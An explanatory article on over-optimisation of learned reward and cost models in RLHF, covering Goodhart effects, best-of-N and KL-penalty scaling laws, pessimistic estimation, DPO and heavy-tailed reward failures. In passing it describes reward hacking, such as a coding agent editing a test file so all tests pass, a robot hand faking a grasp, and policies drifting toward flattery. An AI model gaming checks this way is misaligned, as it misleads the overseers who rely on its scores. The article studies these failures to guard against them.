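# Over-optimisation of learned reward and cost models, and the limits of pessimistic estimation

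## Learned scores, logged data and why the highest score is suspect

Over-optimisation is a failure of systems that learn from a stand-in for what people want. People can't judge every answer a language model might give, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The answers improve at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers stagnate or get worse. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

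The policy is the system being optimised. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Optimisation starts from a reference policy, π0, usually a language model that already follows instructions. Each response has a true reward r*(x, y), meaning how good it really is, and a true harm c*(x, y), but nobody can observe either one directly. Developers have M recorded comparisons, plus a reward model r̂ and a cost model ĉ that they trained on such records. The score a learned model gives a response is called its proxy score. To measure true quality, experimenters need a separate gold score that stands for the truth and that the optimiser never uses.

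### From comparisons to a score

The usual raw material is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links such choices to hidden scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores split the votes evenly. A lead of one point means the better response wins 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. To fit r̂, developers search for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

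L(r̂) = −(1/M) Σ log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator rejected. A pair that r̂ ranks correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the sum; a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point adds 1.31.

This is logistic regression on score differences, as the deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Only the differences matter, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. But Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Over-optimisation is a problem because the order can be right for most responses but wrong among the highest-scoring ones, which are the ones an optimiser selects.

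Harm does need a zero, since a safety limit has to sit somewhere. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label each question-and-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then rank pairs of responses by harmlessness. Their cost model minimises a Bradley–Terry loss in which the more harmful response counts as the winner, plus one extra term for each response:

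−log σ(s · ĉ(x, y)), with s = +1 for a harmful response and s = −1 for a harmless one

The extra term pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. This is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival cost model, objects that k responses yield k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. It gives examples of harmless replies that the older model scores as unsafe, and attributes the errors to alarming keywords such as "lock picking". These errors deserve attention, but the counting argument is weaker than it looks. In the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, every comparison includes the labels of both responses, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. Two harmless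 responses can also differ in cost while both stay below zero, so ranking them need not conflict with their labels.

### Two ways to chase the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, r̂ scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the policy can be very different from the initial one. A cost model is used in the same loop, either as a penalty or as a limit on average harm.

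Best-of-N samples N responses from π0, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy score (or, with a cost model, the lowest). It does not change the weights. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the answers that best-of-N sampling picked for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples the pick was a sponge, with 30 it was a muddled sentence about stirring liquid, and with 100 it was a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score, which came from a larger reward model, fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. One riddle is weak evidence, and at 30,000 samples the pick was a pothole, which got a higher gold score than the sponge. But over many prompts, the average gold score does rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

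### Why selection favours errors

A response can come top because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and picking the top scorer selects for both. Write the proxy score as X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is an independent error. If both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true quality of a response with proxy score s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

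The true gain is the proxy gain times the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality. When X and Z have equal variances, half of the proxy gain is real. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 samples has an average proxy gain of about 2.18, of which 1.09 is real, and the best of 1,000 has an average proxy gain of about 4.58, of which 2.29 is real. The shortfall grows with the number of samples, N, but true quality keeps rising.

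If the same amount of noise affects every candidate, halving all the estimated gains corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. Discounting can improve the choice only when some scores are less certain than others.

The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured did fall, so at least one assumption in this simple model must be wrong. One possibility is the shape of the noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether pushing the proxy too far is merely useless for the true goal or actively harmful to it. For example, suppose that true quality varies by a few points, and that about one response in a thousand, regardless of quality, receives an accidental bonus of random size between 0 and 10,000 points. Best-of-10 includes such a response about 1% of the time and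 mostly picks good answers. Best-of-10,000 includes about ten of them and returns the one with the largest bonus. The bonuses typically differ by hundreds of points, so quality hardly affects which response is chosen, and the chosen response is of roughly average quality. As the number of samples grows, quality therefore rises and then falls back almost to where it began, even though the error is independent of quality. Quality would fall below the starting point only if the errors favoured bad responses.

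The other suspect is error that depends on where the optimiser goes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four effects:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, as in the formula above.
- Extremal: optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers were better throughout the training data and the policy then writes far longer ones.
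- Causal: the optimiser changes a feature that only accompanied quality, for instance by padding answers when it was the information in long answers that made them good.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy for its own ends.

Gao and colleagues expect the extremal effect to be the main cause of the fall in their experiments, but this is their interpretation and they did not isolate the effect. They thought the models of the time were too weak to produce the adversarial effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. This explains why the extremal effect is harder to predict, since ordinary data contain little sign of it.

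### How far a policy has moved

If the danger lies in unfamiliar regions, it helps to measure how far a policy has gone from its starting point. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π0) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π0(y | x))

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If π0 gives two answers with equal probability and π always gives one of them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

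For best-of-N, researchers commonly compute the divergence as log N − (N−1)/N. This gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in sampling adds only about 4.5 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as an equality. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats for any N, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the N samples rarely contain a repeat. Long free-form answers often come close to meeting this condition, unlike answers to yes-or-no questions.

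Coverage asks a slightly different question: how well does the reference policy, or the recorded data, represent the responses that π would produce? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it as

C = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y | x) / π0(y | x)

Despite its name, a large C means poor coverage. C equals 1 if π is identical to π0, and 100 if π always gives a response that π0 gives 1% of the time.

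KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while coverage averages the ratio, so the two can differ greatly. Take a policy that follows π0 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response to which π0 assigns a probability of one in a million. Its KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, which suggests it has barely moved from π0, but its coverage C is about 101.

A large C matters because developers can usually check a reward model only on familiar responses. Suppose r̂ is perfect except on one type of response, which makes up 1% of what π0 produces and which r̂ scores one point too high. Its mean squared error under π0 is 0.01, small enough to pass most checks. A policy that produces only that type of response has a C of at least 100, and r̂ scores every one of its responses one point too high.

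### Assuming the worst

The judgements are often logged data, meaning that people recorded them earlier, on responses from some other policy, and nobody can collect more. The optimised policy then produces responses unlike those in the log, a mismatch called distribution shift. Many reward models may fit the log about equally well, and together they form an uncertainty set. These models can agree closely on responses similar to those in the log but disagree widely on others.

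Pessimism means judging each option by its worst plausible value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains this with a choice between slot machine arms, where the log contains only a few pulls of some arms. The same reasoning applies to styles of answer. Suppose a familiar style has an estimated reward of 0.70, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 0.75, and a rare style has an estimate of 0.90, with a range from 0.40 to 1.40. Choosing the highest estimate would select the rare style, but a pessimistic rule selects the familiar one because its lower bound is higher.

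If the ranges contain the true values, this rule guarantees that the loss from choosing wrongly can't exceed the amount by which the best option's lower bound understates its true value. This is because the chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. Uncertainty about worse options therefore doesn't raise the limit. But the loss can still be large when the best option's value is uncertain. If the rare style in this example is really worth 1.00, the cautious choice could lose as much as 0.35, and the guarantee allows for 0.60.

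A pessimistic estimate uses the lowest plausible value for a reward but the highest for a cost, which measures harm. If a response has an estimated cost of −0.5 and a plausible range from −1.3 to 0.3, it passes a limit of zero on the estimate but fails on the upper bound. Using the lower bound for cost by mistake would favour responses because their harm is uncertain.

### Three sources of error, and a different problem

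Everything in the guarantee hangs on whether the range contains the truth, and that depends on what went wrong with the data.

With too little data, many different reward models fit, so the range of scores they give is wide, and a pessimistic rule can use that range to lower the most uncertain scores. More comparisons of the same kind will narrow the range.

Data from the wrong region are a harder problem. A million comparisons between short answers reveal very little about long ones, and a million more won't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the source of the rejected responses (the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator) determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Pessimism can still work here if the range of estimated scores widens where the data run out, but it may not widen. If every model under consideration assumes that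 quality rises linearly with length, their scores for absurdly long answers will agree and will all be wrong. This error is called misspecification, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

Labels that miss what was intended are another form of misspecification, and the worst case for pessimistic estimation. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More ratings from the same viewpoint would have made the estimate more precise and raised the lower bound towards a score for looking successful. Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up can't capture this kind of error, because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth. In a real training run, different sources of error mix, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an open question which of the many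 errors in training produce which failures.

Exploiting a bug in a test or grader is a related problem that needs a different fix. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may edit the test file so that every test passes. This involves no error in estimating reward from human judgements, and the range of plausible rewards would be no wider for that response, so someone has to repair the test itself. The terms for the two problems overlap. Gao and colleagues class over-optimisation of reward models as a special case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, while Huang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the decline in best-of-N performance under a learned reward. With a learned reward, there is usually no single faulty line to fix, because the errors are scattered among responses that nobody has judged, and the optimiser tends to find them before the developers do.

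## Finding the turning point with a synthetic judge

Optimising against a learned score will eventually mislead developers, so they need to estimate when. The direct way is to collect fresh human judgements at every stage of optimisation and see when they stop improving. This is expensive because the differences in quality are small, so each estimate needs many judgements, and a curve needs many estimates. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained earlier on real human comparisons, and treating its scores as the truth.

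The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and fitted proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and separately by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score during optimisation. A gold score of 0 is the average for the starting policy, and one unit is one standard deviation.

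### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. The gold score R followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The second formula is wrong near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried extrapolated worse.

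Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it reaches βd.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

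| Samples, N | Divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The top of this curve is very flat. Ten samples already give 72% of the best possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of that gain. Bringing the gold score back down to zero would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The compute needed for best-of-N grows so quickly that people will usually stop before over-optimisation does serious damage.

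Reinforcement learning has no similar slowdown. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The peak is also harder to locate in advance, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, the peak comes at 20 nats if β = 0.4 and at 35 nats if β is 10% smaller.

The best-of-N figures in nats are upper bounds. Beirami and colleagues show that they exceed the true values by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. At 1,400 samples, the error is therefore below 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above about one in 40 million. This error does not affect the number of samples at the peak, because Gao and colleagues used the same formula to calculate d from N when they fitted their curves.

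### What moved the peak and what didn't

Many formulas with two adjustable constants can fit a hump, so a good fit alone proves little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. They checked that constants fitted to the early part of a run could predict the later part, but this wasn't a true advance prediction. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which is a drawback because developers can continuously watch only the proxy score in a real training run.

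Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. With both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α worked for every size. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the judge's score mainly to unfamiliar responses, so they interpret the decline in β as a gain in robustness.

More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Assigning even odds to every pair gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss on held-out pairs only to 0.686, and four passes over them reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Repeated training on the same comparisons was therefore no substitute for new ones. Larger proxies didn't need many fewer comparisons than small ones to cross the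 threshold, but this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of their set-up.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a more capable policy could plausibly find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. When the researchers replaced the policy with one of 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and improved less. This comparison involved only two policies, both tiny by the standards of 2026, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

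Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimisation with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Surprisingly, in these experiments, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same distance from the starting point. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would, and raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues say the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and it leaves open what a penalty can guarantee in theory.

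The same limit on KL divergence won't keep both reinforcement learning and best-of-N safe, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy's and the judge's scores and reached a higher peak in the judge's score.

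All of these curves come from one family of models and one set of prompts, except for a similar-looking result on a question-answering task. The pattern has since appeared elsewhere. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, took a policy trained on medical questions with rubric rewards, which depend on how many written criteria a response meets, and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The policy's gold score rose to 31.2% at about step 240 and had declined by step 600, while its proxy score climbed to 72%.

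Still, an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its ranking is perfect, so best-of-N can't systematically make the answers worse. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that allows other shapes, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement. The shape depends on which responses the proxy scores wrongly, and by how much compared with the others.

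### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect on α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It starts with a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which somebody chose without knowing the rewards. A policy may use the results in any way it likes, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its average gain in true reward over the reference policy then can't exceed

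σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof establishes two separate ceilings, and the lower one applies.

The first comes from the divergence. In this model, the reference policy chooses responses without regard to reward, so its reward is a normal draw and very high rewards are extremely rare. Staying within K nats of the reference limits how much more common a policy can make them. A standard inequality relating KL divergence to exponential averages shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, where the gold score grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence.

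The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average in expectation by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

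If σ = 1 and p = 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.90, and divergence beyond 7.6 nats brings no benefit. A million comparisons raise the limit to 4.45. Ten times as much data therefore raises the limit by 14% and makes about 2.3 more nats of divergence useful.

Aouad and colleagues describe a strategy that compares every pair within a small group of about √(2M) responses. When both the data and the divergence budget are large, this strategy gets within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, even if the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

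However, the theorem is an incomplete guide to setting K. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so developers can use the formula to work out how fast the budget should grow with the data, but not where it should start. The independence assumption is also drastic. Reward models are useful because judgements about some responses carry over to others, and the theorem accounts for this only through p.

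To test the role of the data, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on ten different amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, to look for the number of samples at which the gold score peaked and to examine how the peak's height depended on M.

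For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but very weak evidence for taking the square root of log M, because √log M is almost a straight-line function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The two differ by at most about 4% of the range. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The advantage of √log M is clearer for the larger proxies, at least with noiseless labels.

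The choice of curve matters for extrapolation. If the two curves match at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, a further hundredfold increase in data adds 74% of the gain between those two points under the log M curve, but 59% under the other.

The variety of prompts and the number of weight updates also changed with M. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger data sets had more varied prompts. The proxies were trained for one pass over the data in batches of 600, so the smallest data set gave one update and the largest gave 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that the number of updates wasn't the main factor, but it used different models and at least 2,000 comparisons.

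No policy was trained in these experiments. Besides best-of-N, Aouad and colleagues used a method called tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 sampled responses a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But a policy in training can also learn to write responses that the reference policy would almost never produce, and the proxy has been checked least on those responses. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

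### Why a correct average can't be over-optimised

In this theory, the limit on true reward levels off once the data run out, and further optimisation achieves nothing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, further optimisation reduced true reward. The results differ because Aouad and colleagues' proof uses a different kind of proxy from the one developers train.

Their proxy is the posterior mean. For each response, it is the average of the true reward over every reward function that remains possible, with each function weighted by its probability given the data:

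r̂(x, y) = E[r*(x, y) | data]

Now let a policy choose a response using only the prompt, the data and chance. Once the data are fixed, the expected true reward of any response it might choose is r̂, by definition. Averaging over all the choices that the policy might make gives

expected true reward = expected proxy reward

This holds for every such policy, including one that optimises r̂ as hard as it can. A larger divergence budget adds policies without removing any, so the best attainable proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the expected true reward. If true reward falls as the proxy score rises, the proxy wasn't the correct posterior mean.

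The idea is older than reward models. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but not once it has been selected for being the highest. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend Bayesian adjustments to the estimates, because a posterior mean is right on average for a given estimate and remains so after selection.

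Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and measurements of them are unbiased with normally distributed errors. A familiar kind of answer scores 1.2 on a measurement with error variance 0.25, and an unusual one scores 2.0 on a measurement with error variance 4. The posterior mean rewards are 1.2/1.25 = 0.96 and 2.0/5 = 0.40. Anyone who goes by the raw scores picks the unusual answer and expects a reward of 2.0, but gets 0.40 on average.

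Ordinary training doesn't make this adjustment. It searches for one set of weights that makes the recorded choices probable, and unfamiliar responses get whatever scores those weights imply. A posterior mean would average over all the models that fit the data. Where those models disagree, high and low scores would partly cancel out, moving the average back towards the score expected without any data. Multiplying every score by the same factor, as Gao and colleagues did after the experiment, doesn't replace this averaging, because it doesn't change the ranking.

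The guarantee holds only on average over the reward functions that seemed possible beforehand, so optimisation can still go wrong for the one that turns out to be true. It also requires the right prior probabilities and the right account of how labels arise. A single fall could therefore be bad luck, but luck is a poor explanation for falls that recur across different judges, tasks and training methods. For proxies in general, the outcome can be much worse than levelling off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy objective tends to do worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance.

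Someone who had the correct posterior mean and cared only about expected reward would have no reason to use a lower bound, and would sometimes choose a worse option by using one. Pessimism is meant for people who can't compute that mean, because it requires only a range that contains the true value, not the probability of each value in the range.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Since fitted reward models are the weak point, it might seem safer to do without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded comparisons themselves, with the loss

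−log σ(λ log[π(y_w | x)/π0(y_w | x)] − λ log[π(y_l | x)/π0(y_l | x)])

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with λ log(π/π0) in place of the reward. Minimising it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and λ controls how far the policy moves from π0. The policy now contains an implicit reward model, so it has no separate scorer to exploit, but errors in the implicit model directly affect its behaviour.

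Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. This share again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from π0. The policies with the loosest limits did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

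Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either equation.

The cause can't be quite the same as before, because the policy doesn't generate new responses for a proxy to misjudge. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, the first two equally likely under the reference policy. Two annotators compare those two and disagree, and nobody sees the third. Any policy that makes the first two equally likely then minimises the DPO loss, whether it gives each of them half the time or almost always gives the third. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences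 absent from the data.

Measuring how accurately a reward model predicts preferences, a common check, doesn't catch the problem either. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy's summaries. Gao and colleagues, however, had found some weak evidence that separate reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation. Neither result would justify using accuracy on familiar pairs to decide when to stop training.

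### The gap between labels and intent

A synthetic judge can reveal a turning point only if errors in predicting the judge cause it. If annotators favour flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices will also give those answers higher scores. The gold score can then keep rising as the policy becomes more flattering and its answers get worse, in which case the graph will have no peak.

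Adding noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce this problem. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared preference for flattery becomes easier to learn as the data grow. The posterior-mean argument doesn't help either if the assumed model of how labels are produced omits this preference, because the posterior mean will then converge to quality plus flattery.

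The gold model in the original experiment was flawed. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". Such flaws don't affect measurements of how well a small model imitates a larger one, but they weaken a rising gold score as evidence that people would be happier with the answers.

A judge that had no part in the labelling, such as GPT-4 in Rafailov and colleagues' study, can expose some of these errors, but not the ones it shares with the annotators. This is also true of human judges. If the people who check the final answers are impressed by the same things as the annotators, their approval will rise with the proxy score.

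## Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers can rarely measure true quality while a policy is training, so they can't simply stop at the peak. The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

(average of r̂(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where β is the price of one nat of divergence. With β = 0.5, a further nat is worth its cost only if it raises the average score by more than half a point.

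If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the same formula for a fixed limit on KL divergence. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than another becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to it than before.

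The argument for the penalty is that a reward model should be accurate on responses like those it learned from. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate, though it limits how much the policy can learn. The inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' divergence ceiling makes the argument precise. Suppose that the errors r̂ − r* on the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference then has an average error of at most σ√(2K). If σ = 0.5, the reward model overrates the policy's responses by an average of at most 1 point at 2 nats and 0.1 points at 0.02 nats.

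But the penalty measures distance from π0, while the reward model's accuracy depends on its training data. If that data came from some other model, staying close to π0 may not keep the policy close to the responses annotators judged. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good responses from overrated ones. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy score alone determines which becomes more likely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. Whether it can guarantee anything more depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

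### Buying a high score with rare responses

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every a > 0,

e^(at) · P(score > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

Otherwise the tail is light, as it is for normal and exponential distributions. A power law such as P(score > t) = t^(−2) has a heavy tail.

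Their theorem concerns a reference policy whose scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and stays within the limit. One can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and shrinking all the other probabilities in proportion. The responses above t then contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

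Under the power law above, with t = 1,000,000 and c = 10, the reference policy scores above a million once in 10¹² responses, and the new policy does so once in 100,000. Those responses score two million on average, so the mean score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is about 0.00015 nats. With an exponential tail, P(score > t) = e^(−t), raising that probability to 10/t would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats for any large t. With a normal tail, the divergence would grow with t.

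Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can reweight whole responses this way even though it chooses one token at a time. This is possible because each token is just added to the text and the score depends only on the finished response.

In the example, the policy behaves like the reference 99,999 times out of 100,000. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise appreciably at such a small divergence, so nearly all of the 20-point gain is error. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a bit misleading here, because the theorem doesn't require true quality to fall. The catastrophe is that the score rises a lot without any appreciable improvement in true quality.

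Increasing β doesn't help when the score is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r̂/β) under π0 is infinite for every β. The formula for the best policy is then undefined, and the penalised objective has no upper limit.

Other measures of distance are sensitive to the change. C is about 101, as in the first section's example of a rare response, so a chi-squared penalty, which is based on C − 1, would be large. Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give large probability ratios more weight than KL does. They prove that limiting it also limits the gain in score, provided the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to constants. Their result covers many heavy tails, but not power laws like the one in the example.

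### Light tails help if errors are independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β can raise average true quality as far as one likes if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

In the formula for the best policy, the weight exp(r̂/β) splits into exp(r*/β) times exp(error/β), because r̂ is true quality r* plus error. If the error is independent of quality, the second factor favours no level of quality over another. If quality and error are also both normal, the optimised policy has the same distribution of true quality as if developers had optimised r* itself with the same β.

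Error in the reward model still makes the policy move further from the starting model than the gain in quality requires. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, error has a standard deviation of 2, and β = 0.5, the score rises by 10 points, but only 2 of those points reflect better quality, and the policy moves 10 nats. With a perfect reward model, the policy would gain the same 2 points of quality by moving 2 nats.

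Real responses can't be infinitely good, so Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, assumed an upper limit on true quality and studied how the quality of the response selected by best-of-N changes as N grows. With independent normal errors, quality approaches that limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off above its starting average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to that average, as in the earlier example with accidental bonuses.

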